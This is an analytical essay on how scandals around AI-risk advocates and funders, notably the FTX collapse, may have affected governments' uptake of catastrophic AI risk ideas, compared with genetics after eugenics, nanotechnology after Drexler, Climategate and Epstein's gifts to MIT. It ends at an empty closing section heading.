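# How scandals around prominent advocates and funders have affected the policy uptake of AI risk ideas

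## Who carried AI risk ideas, and how a scandal could affect policy

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction. Governments now treat it as a matter for policy. In 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, convened an international summit on it, and in 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, largely about it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper sceptical of the whole case for catastrophic risk, cites both events but contends that the arguments for the risk have not kept pace with interest in it.

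For most of the preceding twenty years, few people warned publicly about AI risk. Many of them knew one another, and a handful of donors paid for much of their work. Since November 2022, the group has suffered a run of reputational shocks, sudden public events that lower the standing of a person, funder or group identified with an idea. The first was the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had become one of the group's big donors. Whether these shocks changed what governments did about AI depends partly on who the advocates were and partly on what one counts as a change.

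### The early advocates

Concern about AI risk predates these advocates. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that the catastrophe of machine dominance drew nearer as machines became more efficient and operated at a higher psychological level. These advocates later added institutes, a literature and paid jobs.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. Sandberg (2024) reports in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history, that in its early years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides its director and spent much of its time on the ethics of human enhancement. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out early or loses its long-term potential. The chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*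 (2014), which became a New York Times bestseller. Much of this literature relies on two claims that the institute helped to formalise. The orthogonality thesis holds that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that systems with very different goals would have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and freedom from interference.

Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on AI outside the universities. In 2000 he and two others founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which aimed to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. By MIRI's account, he realised within about three years that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem, and most of the institute's research turned to it. His blog posts on reasoning, morality and AI led to the forum LessWrong. Many early arguments about AI risk took shape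 in the network around that forum, known as the rationalist community. Sandberg also traces LessWrong to Overcoming Bias, a group blog that began in 2006 as part of the outreach of FHI in Oxford. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophes. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* names the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as key funders of this early scene. It describes the scene as close to transhumanism, the project of using technology to surpass human biological limits, until the two gradually separated after 2013.

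Many more people came from effective altruism (EA). The movement's introductory page, *Find the best ways to help others*, defines EA as using evidence and careful reasoning to find the best ways of helping others, and acting on the results. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) dates the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started a pledge to give at least 10% of one's income to the most effective charities.

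The road from there to AI ran through longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. If people not yet born matter as much as people alive today, and if there could be vastly more of them, then even a small cut in the chance of extinction outweighs most other good works. Ord worked at FHI, and Sandberg describes traffic in both directions: the movement took existential risk from the institute, and the institute took from the movement a way of choosing its research topics. (One can fear AI without any of this, of course. A catastrophe within a few decades would kill people who are already here.)

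### Who paid

The main donor was Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), which draws mostly on the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of 323 events in the field from 2005 to June 2026, describes AI safety as a one-donor field until government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The same dataset shows Open Philanthropy's yearly spending on technical safety work rising from $1.19 million in 2015 to $81.7 million in 2021, though large single grants distort the series. In 2017, $30 million of the $43.2 million total went to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy also gave $55 million in 2019 to found a policy centre at Georgetown University in Washington.

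Open Philanthropy funded both institutes described above. It gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and Sandberg reports that the donation behind the bigger grant was then the largest in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. MIRI had received over $14.7 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The whole field was tiny. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a profile from August 2022, put worldwide spending on the worst AI risks at around $50 million in 2020. It counted about 300 people working directly on the problem, perhaps a third of them on strategy, policy or advocacy.

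The FTX Future Fund looked enormous next to those numbers. Its *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) promised at least $100 million in grants that year across several causes and allowed for as much as $1 billion. Most of the money came from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who had set out at twenty to "earn to give", or make a fortune to donate. The fund's four-person team included MacAskill and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former FHI intern. AI safety received a modest share of the money. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds $18.7 million in named grants between February and August 2022 and estimates about $32 million overall. The fund shut down when FTX went bankrupt in November.

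Outsiders have described all this as a single community. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, call it an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. In *EA Safety*, Rao (2026), a critic with friends of nearly twenty years in the rationalist scene, thinks it pointless to argue about who is a member because the boundaries between rationalism, effective altruism, longtermism and AI safety are so porous. Both are critical of the community, but the insiders' own histories support them on this point, since they describe a shared blog, conferences and donor. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* adds that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, which let them avoid its baggage but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths.

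There were exceptions. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) lists several people whose standing owed nothing to effective altruism. Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, founded a centre for existential risk at Cambridge in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and with Tallinn. In April 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published a widely noticed warning with Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, followed in May, and Elon Musk gave it $10 million for research. Even these groups had ties to FHI. The Cambridge centre's first executive director came from there, and FHI researchers received $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants. A scandal at a cryptocurrency exchange could not have hurt Hawking's reputation, but it could hurt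 the budgets and reputations of many of the people who worked on AI risk full time.

### Four steps of policy uptake

Policy uptake is the degree to which an idea enters official attention, official texts, public institutions and binding law. Each step requires a different kind of evidence.

Official attention means that people in government spend time on the idea, without necessarily committing to act on it. Evidence of it includes hearings, invitations, meeting records and speeches, but not newspaper coverage alone. By this measure, the early advocates did well before 2022. Bostrom addressed a United Nations audience in October 2015, and Sandberg names eight people from FHI whom the UK Parliament invited to present. Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, an outside account, also describes the institute's researchers as among the first to bring superintelligent AI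 before such bodies.

An official text, such as a strategy paper, is evidence that policymakers have taken up ideas about catastrophic AI risk if it mentions extinction or loss of control, but not if it only promises "safe and trustworthy AI". Ord contributed to the UN's 2020 Human Development Report, and the British prime minister quoted his book on existential risk, *The Precipice*, before the UN General Assembly. Both are evidence of uptake, but they concern existential risk in general, and AI only as part of it.

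A public institution, such as the AI Safety Institute the UK set up in 2023, has a budget, staff and a mandate that can outlast the minister who created it. Whether such a body has taken up AI risk ideas has to be judged from its mandate and its staff's daily work, because a body with "safety" in its name might spend its time on fraud, and loss of control might be handled by one without the word.

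Binding law is the strictest step. It requires a duty in force that specifically concerns catastrophic harm and that a court or regulator can apply to a company. SB 1047 does not qualify because the governor vetoed it after the legislature passed it. It counts only as strong evidence of attention and as an official text of a sort.

The steps need not happen in order, and a scandal may affect one without affecting the others. For example, it could keep an expert off a witness list without changing an already drafted statute.

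### Five ways a shock could act

A scandal can affect policy most obviously through funding. When a donor is ruined or frightened and stops giving, researchers, lobbyists and government fellows lose their jobs, and officials hear less from them. This would be visible in grant databases and staff numbers. The effect may be delayed because grants often run for several years, and it may not occur at all if another donor replaces the funding.

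A scandal can also cut off access to policymakers for the people who promote AI risk ideas. Officials may stop returning calls from anyone close to it, and a minister's office can quickly drop an adviser without recording why. Witness lists and advisory panel membership therefore give only a partial record of who lost access. With perhaps a hundred people working on strategy and policy, the field would suffer if a few well-connected ones were shut out.

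A scandal also lets opponents attack by association, which means discrediting a proposal by pointing to who holds, funds or inspired it. Forlini describes the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism in September 2026 as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. Such attacks are easy to find in speeches and letters, but it is harder to find a legislator whose vote they changed, which is the only evidence that would show they affected policy.

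A scandal may also silence allies. An academic or an official who takes the risk seriously may stop mentioning it, or talk about "robustness" instead. Two years before FTX fell, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) treated a similar problem as a danger in its own right, warning that society could fail to deal with existential risk from AI because people find it hard to talk about. It called for attention to whether AI researchers feel comfortable stating their views honestly, to each other and in public. This channel is the hardest to observe, since the evidence would be things people did not say. Anonymous surveys could catch some of it by comparing what researchers believe with what they publish.

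The last channel could instead increase uptake. When a discredited figure loses influence, someone with no ties to him can take over as an advocate and may get a better hearing than he did. A scandal could therefore raise uptake overall, or the gains from new advocates could offset large harm done through money and access. In the second case, the net effect would be near zero, and the scandal would appear to have had no effect.

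### When disgrace is evidence

To see whether a scandal should change anyone's mind about AI, suppose a legislative staffer cannot judge the technical arguments and has to rely on testimony. Under Bayes' rule, she should multiply her odds that a warning is true by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the messenger is to give the warning if it is true than if it is false. All the numbers that follow are invented.

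She starts by giving the warning a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. A messenger she trusts then repeats it to her. She thinks he would speak up 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% if it were not, a ratio of 4. This raises the odds to 4 to 9 and the probability to 4/13, or 31%. After the scandal, she suspects that he would have said the same thing 40% of the time even if it were false, perhaps because his income depended on it. The ratio falls to 2 and the probability to 18%. A second, independent source with a ratio of 4 then gives her the same warning.

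| What the staffer has to go on | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Her starting view | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| A trusted messenger (ratio 4) | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| The same messenger after the scandal (ratio 2) | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| That messenger plus an independent source (ratios 2 and 4) | 8 to 9 | 47% |

The 18% is still above the 10% she started from. If she stopped trusting the man altogether, the likelihood ratio for his warning would fall to 1 and her estimate would return to 10%. It would drop below 10% only if she thought he was more likely to warn of danger when there was none than when it was real, which is an odd belief to hold about anybody. Concluding that the danger is imaginary because he is a crook requires that belief.

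The 47% assumes that the two sources are independent. If the danger is real, the second source must be equally likely to warn her whether or not the first one did, and the same must hold if the danger is not real. A source who took the idea from the first man's book breaks this assumption, and one who depends on the same donor's grants may break it too. If the second source only repeats the first, her probability stays at 18%. In this small network, Bostrom and Yudkowsky shared a conference, a funder and ties to a forum's origins, so anyone who counted them as fully independent sources was overcounting long before any scandal. A shock to the shared funder could also lower both ratios at once.

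The ratio drops only if the misconduct bears on how the person came to give the warning. Faked evidence for the claim would lower it, as would a hidden payment for making the claim or a record of terrible judgement on similar questions. An offensive remark on some other topic would mostly leave it unchanged. Where the staffer can check an argument herself, the character of the person who thought of it doesn't matter.

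By this standard, Bankman-Fried's fraud is nearly irrelevant to whether advanced AI is dangerous. He supplied money, and *Superintelligence* was published eight years before his Future Fund opened. His money could distort only the number of people working on the subject. Shazeda Ahmed, who led the study of the field's epistemic culture, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors used Future Fund grants to avoid teaching for a semester and never looked into the ideology behind the money. If grants draw people into a subject, the number of people working on it is weaker evidence of its importance. This would be just as true of an honest donor's grants, and the scandal only draws attention to it.

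Rao gives a reason to think that conduct and argument are connected. He traces both the community's strange behaviour and its approach to AI to abstract, numerical moral reasoning, which is good at expressing doubt within a model but bad at doubting the model itself. If he is right, a disaster that grew out of that reasoning is evidence of its quality, and the staffer should give less weight to whatever else it produced. The disagreement is then about how much of the case for AI risk rests on this reasoning. The longtermist ranking of AI above malaria does rest on it. The claim that people could lose control of a very capable machine does not seem to, since Wiener made it in 1960 without expected-value calculations about future generations. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* disputes the arguments that such machines would seek power, and the strength of that kind of criticism does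 not depend on how advocates behave.

### Why cause is hard to show

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen days later, on 30 November. Comparing AI policy in 2021 with AI policy in 2023 therefore cannot, by itself, separate the effects of the two events.

Uptake rose sharply after the scandal. *A genealogy of AI safety* records grants for AI governance growing from $10.3 million in 2022 to $18.4 million in 2023, and half a dozen public bodies starting to fund the field. The compiler covered recent years in more detail than early ones, so the growth in recorded events is partly an artefact. MIRI credits the success of ChatGPT with the much wider discussion of extinction in 2023, which is far more believable than the idea that a huge fraud by a leading donor helped the cause. But if ChatGPT's effect outweighed the scandal's, the size of the scandal's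 effect remains unknown, because uptake could have risen whether the scandal did no harm or a lot. Ahmed recalled asking her co-authors in 2022 what their study would be worth if the whole community had dissolved by the following year. It grew instead, which shows that the community survived the scandal but tells us very little about how much further its ideas might have spread otherwise.

Timing can also mislead because opponents choose when to attack, and they have little reason to discredit an idea that isn't gaining support. The September 2026 campaign came when public worry was already high; Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Attacks and uptake will therefore tend to rise together even if every attack does damage. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish debate, draws on earlier research that found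 that elite politics and agenda-setting media influence each other, so a burst of coverage may cause official interest or result from it.

Comparing causes that shared a funder can show the scandal's effect better than comparing AI policy before and after it. By mid-2022 the Future Fund had committed about $30 million to biological risk and recovery from catastrophe, and about $20 million to AI. Both causes lost the donor, but only AI gained attention from the release of ChatGPT. If pandemic preparedness lost ground with officials after November 2022 in places where it had relied on the funder's network, the scandal may well have hurt AI policy too, with the surge of interest in AI hiding the damage. But governments were also weary of COVID-19 by then, which could itself explain a loss of ground.

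Another approach is to compare how two bills with much the same duties fare, one from sponsors close to effective altruism and one from sponsors with no such ties. But no two bills match exactly, and a sponsor who has watched the first one fail will usually weaken the second.

Researchers can compare successive versions of an official text to find when a phrase such as "loss of control" was removed, and sometimes who asked for the change. Scandal is only one possible cause of such a change, and a new government is another. The British and American AI safety institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, after changes of government in both countries.

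Only survey experiments fully eliminate the timing problem. A researcher gives everyone the same warning about AI, attributes it at random to different messengers, and tells some respondents about a scandal. Any difference in belief between the groups, beyond chance, must then come from the messenger or the scandal. However, these experiments usually measure how ordinary people react a few minutes after reading a paragraph, and their samples seldom include the staffers who work on legislation.

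## How earlier fields separated themselves from discredited figures

AI safety is one of several fields in which a founder, patron or famous colleague has become a liability. Geneticists, nanotechnologists, climate scientists and the administrators of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) all faced this problem before 2022. Each group tried some insulation strategy, meaning a step that a field or organisation takes to keep one person's or funder's disgrace from damaging its ideas. Enough time has passed to see roughly how those strategies turned out. However, the sample includes only groups that survived, and a field that collapsed with its founder would have left fewer people to record what happened.

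### Human genetics after eugenics

Eugenics was the programme of improving human populations by controlling who had children. Francis Galton coined the word in 1883, and for decades few people could clearly separate eugenics from genetics. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first two presidents of Britain's Genetical Society both had ties to the Eugenics Education Society. One of them, Reginald Punnett, told a eugenics congress in 1912 that "feeble-mindedness" was a promising target for elimination. Thirty US states had eugenic laws for involuntary sterilisation by 1931, and such programmes sterilised about 70,000 people over the twentieth century, according to the American Society of Human Genetics' *Facing Our History* (2023). Nazi Germany modelled its own sterilisation law on a draft by the American eugenicist Harry Laughlin.

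William Bateson, who gave genetics its name, tried early on to keep it apart from eugenics. When eugenicists invited him to lecture in 1921, he told them that both groups would do better "without organic connexion". He broadly approved of their aims but worried that a young science might be absorbed into its own application. The Genetical Society largely kept its distance after that and stayed neutral in public, which some members came to regret. Redcliffe Salaman complained to The Times in 1930 that this aloofness had been unwise, because eugenicists could now speak as though the whole profession supported them.

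Lionel Penrose went much further. In 1945 he became Galton Professor of Eugenics at University College London (UCL). The title embarrassed him so much that he avoided the department's headed notepaper. In 1954 he changed the name of its journal from the *Annals of Eugenics* to the *Annals of Human Genetics*. Renaming the department took longer because Galton's bequest had paid for it and administrators feared legal complications, but by 1963 it was the Department of Human Genetics and Biometry.

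By then the work itself had changed. In 1938, sixteen years before he changed the journal's title, Penrose had published a survey of 1,280 cases of "mental defect" that found a mix of genetic and environmental causes where eugenicists had presumed simple inheritance. He later drew on the work of Ronald Fisher, his predecessor in the chair and a lifelong eugenicist, who had worked out how to divide the variation in a trait into parts with different causes. Penrose applied the method to intelligence and argued that the resemblance between relatives left plenty of room for causes other than genes, and that growing up in the same home inflated that resemblance. If so, a slightly better environment could outweigh, within one generation, anything that selective breeding might achieve. Under him the laboratory moved from pedigrees and mass surveys to medical and biological experiments, and it drew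 geneticists from several continents.

Aylward and colleagues reject the idea that better science ended eugenics, and they give a good example. Punnett calculated in 1917 that sterilising or segregating everyone diagnosed as feeble-minded would need more than 250 generations, about 8,000 years, to reduce the condition from 3 in 1,000 people to 1 in 100,000. He assumed that the condition came from a single recessive gene, carried mostly by healthy people, and that people choose their mates at random. Critics of eugenics seized on the result. Fisher replied in 1924 that, even on Punnett's assumptions, a eugenic programme could make progress within one generation. He added that people mate largely within their social class, which concentrates the condition in fewer families and would make the programme more effective. More sophisticated genetics had made eugenics look more practical. Penrose's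 reforms at UCL therefore mattered in their own right, because they took away the movement's most respectable home in British academia.

American geneticists founded the American Society of Human Genetics in 1948 partly to restore their field's credibility, but then elected many people from the eugenics movement to run it. Nine of its presidents also led the American Eugenics Society or sat on its board, three of them while president of the new society. One of the nine, Claude Nash Herndon, performed involuntary sterilisations for North Carolina's programme. He also pressed the new society to name its highest award after his mentor, who had promoted such operations.

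The American Eugenics Society was thinking about its vocabulary long before it became the Society for the Study of Social Biology in 1972. At a conference it held for publicists in 1937, the writer A. E. Wiggam advised that the best way to write about eugenics was "not to write about eugenics at all", according to society records quoted in *Christianity and Eugenics*. Before the name change, the society also found a new backer in the Population Council, which had Rockefeller money and gave it offices and financial support from the early 1950s, according to the American Philosophical Society's *A Guide to the Genetics Collections at the APS*.

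It is hard to say when genetics separated itself from eugenics. The American Society of Human Genetics, in its 2023 report, dated the collapse of public support for eugenics to the discovery of what the Nazis had done with it. Resta and Paul (2023), in *The American Society of Human Genetics Struggles to Face Its Past*, reply that eminent scientists, including Francis Crick and Linus Pauling, went on arguing for control over human reproduction into the 1970s, often still calling it eugenics. They are particularly scathing about the report's portrayal of H. J. Muller, the society's first president, as a critic of eugenics. Muller did attack the movement's class and race prejudice, but in his 1949 presidential address, when the society was about a year old, he also proposed that the 3% of people with the heaviest load of harmful mutations should volunteer not to have children.

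A new professional norm of avoiding controversy also made the society slower to address its past. When the physicist William Shockley and the psychologist Arthur Jensen claimed in the 1960s that Black Americans were genetically less intelligent, the society issued no rebuttal. Its committee on social issues explained that it could not "categorically state that Jensen is wrong". The society published a formal statement against coercive eugenics in 1999, 51 years after its founding, and an apology in 2023. Resta and Paul point out that by then historians had documented its past for more than thirty years, in readable books available to any member.

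When Britain's Eugenics Society renamed itself the Galton Institute in 1989, it kept its association with eugenics, which Galton had invented. It became the Adelphi Genetics Forum in 2021 because, by its own account in The Biologist's *Adelphi Genetics Forum* (2023), Galton's name had become "toxic" and was hindering its work. The forum says it did not dissolve and start afresh because it would have lost its charitable status, assets and 500 members, and because owning the past seemed more honest. The second change seems to have helped, since the Royal Society of Biology admitted the forum as a member in February 2023, but the new name came with an explicit repudiation of eugenics and a conference on the subject.

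Genetics as a whole did very well, and by the late 1950s it had new departments, chairs and journals. The damage was to its relations with neighbouring fields. *Confronting the Stigma of Perfection* (Ramsden, 2006) describes how demographers after the war blamed biologists for the excesses of eugenics and claimed the study of population for themselves. By 1965, three scientists who wanted to bring the disciplines together found their members "abysmally ignorant of each other's fields". Ramsden argues more broadly that "eugenics" became a label for separating bad science from good and for discrediting rivals. It still works that way, which is partly why the charge that AI risk ideas descend from eugenics has force. Eugenic ideas also outlived Penrose's removal of the word at UCL. Some fifty-five years later, in 2018, it emerged that a secret eugenics conference had met in a UCL lecture theatre,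 as Prospect recounts.

### Nanotechnology without Drexler

Eric Drexler had committed no misconduct. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he described molecular assemblers, machines that would build almost anything by placing atoms and molecules one by one. He also warned that assemblers able to copy themselves might consume the living world, a scenario later called "grey goo". The book did much to make nanotechnology a familiar word. But by the time the US government launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, most of the scientists and companies seeking its funding worked on new materials, coatings and electronics, and they did not want Congress to associate them with runaway machines.

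Their best-known spokesman against Drexler was Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University. The two men debated in Chemical & Engineering News on 1 December 2003, and Baum (2003) introduced the exchange in *Nanotechnology*. Smalley had already objected that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control a reaction, that they would not all fit, and that atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes (the cell's protein factories) build molecules without any. Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from and noted that they work in water, which rules out many materials. Drexler said that his machines would use neither enzymes nor water and would guide reactive molecules together mechanically. Smalley answered that pushing molecules together does not make them react in the way one wants. He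 finished by accusing Drexler and the people around him of having scared children.

That last complaint was about the field's reputation rather than its chemistry. Two days later, the U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) became law, authorising about $3.7 billion in public money for the field over four years. Supporters of Drexler had asked for an official study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, and *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), testimony to the House science committee that April, made the case for taking its consequences seriously. The final Act instead ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly", the ordinary and uncontroversial chemistry in which molecules arrange themselves without any machine to place them.

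Mark Modzelewski of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, openly explained the change to the clause. He said that neither legitimate scientists nor Congress had any interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* reproduces his remarks. It was published by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded and which had good reason to publicise the insult. Even so, the remarks are unusually direct evidence that the clause changed because of whose idea it was.

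Congress may not have lost interest in Drexler's ideas. The New Atlantis (2004) argued that politicians thought they were paying for something like his vision and would have cared much less about stain-resistant trousers. The floor speeches support this. A House Democrat spoke of an age when people could fashion materials "atom by atom", and a Republican senator compared the technology to building a sculpture in the same way. The industry benefited from Drexler's imagery while excluding him. The legislators who voted for the Act were enthusiastically repeating his ideas, which weakens the claim that the industry had to exclude him to win the money.

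The field lost an early, official answer on whether assemblers were possible, though that loss is hard to measure. A credible study in 2003 could have ended fears of grey goo if it found assemblers impossible, or given the government information it would have wanted if it found them possible. Nanotechnology Now's *Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003) made this complaint within a week of the Act, warning that failure to investigate both the promise and the peril might leave people taken by surprise.

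The National Research Council, which carried out the study, also examined molecular manufacturing, although this was not in the study's title. According to the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the council judged self-assembly feasible for simple materials and devices but undemonstrated for complex ones. It favoured experiments on molecular manufacturing rather than dismissing it as science fiction. Drexler continued his work outside the national programme. *Nano-solutions for the 21st century* (Drexler and Pamlin, 2013) opens with a picture of a self-assembled structure of about half a million atoms. Self-assembly, the respectable chemistry that Congress had substituted for Drexler's idea, had become one of the steps towards it. Smalley may still have been right about assemblers, but the fact that nobody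 has built one is weak evidence, because the people best placed to try had good career reasons not to.

### Climate science after the stolen emails

In November 2009 someone broke into a server at the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit and published more than a thousand emails between climate scientists. Critics called it "Climategate" and quoted lines that seemed to show researchers manipulating data and keeping opponents out of journals. Senator James Inhofe demanded criminal investigations of 17 scientists. Weeks later it emerged that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, had wrongly predicted that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035.

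Scientists responded mainly by opening their work to outside review. In Britain, a parliamentary committee, a panel of academics under Lord Oxburgh and a review under Sir Muir Russell all reported in 2010, and none found that the researchers had faked their results. Russell did, however, criticise them for a persistent lack of openness, especially towards people who asked for their data. The InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, examined the IPCC's procedures the same year and recommended stronger management, tighter review and a policy on conflicts of interest. The IPCC adopted such a policy in 2011, together with a protocol for correcting errors.

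In *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust*, Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues (2013) compared national surveys of about 2,200 American adults in 2008 and about 1,000 around the start of 2010. The share who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% to 57%, and the share who blamed mainly human activity fell from 57% to 47%. They concluded that Climategate had significantly reduced belief in global warming and trust in scientists. The loss of trust came mostly from conservatives and people with strongly individualistic values. Americans as a whole still trusted scientists more than any other source on the subject.

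The emails probably caused only a small part of the 14-point fall. Using a slightly different question, the Pew Research Center had found the same drop, from 71% to 57%, between April 2008 and October 2009, and it published its poll before the emails became public. Leiserowitz and colleagues themselves list other possible causes: a bad economy, a new president and Congress, less media coverage of the climate and unusual weather. In a June 2010 survey described in Stanford University's *Trust in Scientists*, about a third of Americans remembered hearing of Climategate, and 71% of those could recall no details. Roughly one adult in ten therefore knew anything specific about the affair half a year later. Some of the others may have become vaguely suspicious without remembering why, but even together these groups seem unlikely to account for a 14-point fall.

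By December 2012 the public seemed to have moved on. In a poll discussed by Legal Planet (2012), 78% of Americans believed that temperatures were rising, and 57% wanted the government to do a great deal or quite a bit about it. (The wording differs from the earlier surveys, so the 78% is not directly comparable with the 57% from 2010.) Only about a third of respondents trusted what scientists said about the environment completely or a lot, so people can apparently accept a conclusion without strongly trusting those who reached it.

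The effect on policy is even less clear. A bill to cap American carbon emissions failed in the Senate in 2010, after the scandal, but also after a recession and an exhausting fight over health care. The record is clearer at the US Environmental Protection Agency. In December 2009, with the story still in the news, the agency formally found that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which gave it the legal basis for regulating them. Opponents cited the emails in petitions asking it to reconsider. The agency reviewed the evidence and denied the petitions in July 2010. Because officials had a legal duty to explain their decision, they had to consider whether the emails changed the science rather than whether they looked bad.

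### Experiments on the messenger's conduct

Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, avoided the problem of rival explanations by using a fictional scientist. They recruited 3,646 Americans online in May 2017 and had each read about a talk in which this scientist, a distinguished climate researcher, urges the audience to use less energy and recommends one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. An audience member then asks about his home. Half the participants, chosen at random, read that he has a modest house and a low energy bill, and the rest that he has a large house, a high bill and no efficient appliances. About 300 people read each combination of policy and house.

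The researcher's big house badly damaged his credibility. On a scale from −1 to +1, the frugal researcher averaged 0.51 and the profligate one 0.07. Support for his policy also fell, but by only about 0.2 points on a five-point scale for five of the six policies. For renewable energy, the most popular policy, the difference was 0.07 and could have been due to chance. As a share of each scale's range, his credibility fell by 22% and support for his policy by about 5%, so his audience held the house against him much more than against his proposal.

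Even the fall in credibility should be discounted somewhat, because one of the six statements behind the score was that the researcher's behaviour is consistent with his advice. Anyone who has just read about his energy bill will naturally rate him lower on that statement. Attari and colleagues also stress that credibility was strongly correlated with support. Of the 81 people in the carbon tax group who rated him most credible, 69 backed the tax. But they asked about the policy before the researcher, so people may have rated him as more credible because they liked the tax. Only the 0.2-point difference between the two houses comes from the random assignment.

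A second experiment, with 1,772 people, tested whether the researcher could regain credibility by changing his behavior. Some participants learned that he used to fly constantly, or waste energy at home, and had since cut back or stopped completely. His credibility returned to about the level of a researcher who had always been frugal with energy, even when he had only cut back.

These results are a decent guide to the effects of hypocrisy but a poor guide to those of fraud, because the researcher's fault was small, legal, closely related to his advice and fixable with loft insulation. The participants were also younger and more liberal than the country as a whole. About 40% called themselves liberal or extremely liberal, and 14% called themselves conservative or extremely conservative. Attari and colleagues concede that support in a survey may never turn into political action, and they cite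 research showing that legislators respond much more to organised activists than to public opinion. A single activist group with a photograph of the house might therefore influence a legislative committee more than a drop of 0.2 points among the public, which might have no effect there.

Some climate scientists applied the lesson to their own conduct. The Tyndall Centre, a British research partnership, published a paper encouraging a low-carbon research culture, and its director, Corinne Le Quéré, flew less. She told Inside Climate News, in *Climate Scientists' Personal Carbon Footprints Come Under Scrutiny*, that conferences often refused when she offered to speak by video. At her stage of career she could miss them without much harm, but the new norm was riskier for younger colleagues, who need to be seen at conferences to get tenure.

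### Epstein's gifts to MIT

MIT's problem was a donor, the financier Jeffrey Epstein. He pleaded guilty in 2008 to soliciting a minor for prostitution, and died in jail in August 2019 while awaiting trial for sex trafficking. MIT hired the law firm Goodwin Procter to find out what he had given and who had agreed to take it. Braceras, Chunias and Martin (2020), in *Report Concerning Jeffrey Epstein's Interactions with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology*, counted ten donations between 2002 and 2017, worth $850,000 in total. He gave $750,000 of that after his conviction.

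Three MIT vice presidents learned in 2013 that the university's Media Lab was taking money from Jeffrey Epstein, a convicted sex offender. They tried to insulate MIT by allowing the gifts only if they stayed anonymous and Epstein did not publicise them. Epstein did not keep quiet, according to the Associated Press' *Epstein gave $850,000 to MIT, visited 9 times, report finds* (2020), and once the story came out, the anonymity looked like proof that MIT had known the arrangement was shameful. MIT Technology Review's *Epstein update* (2020) recounts the finding that Epstein had used two gifts of $50,000 in 2012 to see whether MIT would still accept him. Seth Lloyd, the professor who received them, "purposefully failed" to tell administrators about their source, and MIT put him on paid leave.

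Goodwin Procter's lawyers found serious errors of judgement but no breach of policy, because MIT had no policy on controversial donors (WBUR, *3 MIT Leaders Who Approved Jeffrey Epstein Donations Did 'Serious Damage'*, 2020). They cleared the president, Rafael Reif, of approving the gifts or knowing about Epstein's record at the time. Many on campus did not believe this, or at least found it convenient. New England Public Media (2020) noted that the three administrators most at fault had all left or were about to. Goodwin Procter had also worked for MIT before. The university had hired a second firm with no such history to advise on the findings (The Tech, *Goodwin Procter report says senior members of MIT's administration approved Epstein's donations*, 2020), which suggests that its governing board expected Goodwin Procter's past work for MIT to be a problem.

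MIT then wrote the rules it had lacked and set up a committee to vet contentious gifts before accepting them. It also gave a sum equal to Epstein's donations to charities for survivors of sexual abuse. Joi Ito, the Media Lab's director, had already resigned in September 2019. The lab survived, and nobody argued that its research was wrong because Epstein had helped to pay for it. But his gifts were trivial for a university with an endowment of more than $17 billion. MIT could have refused them all without cancelling any projects, which leaves a committee free to be strict. A small field that gets most of its money from one or two people has a much harder time applying the same rule.

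### What the strategies achieved

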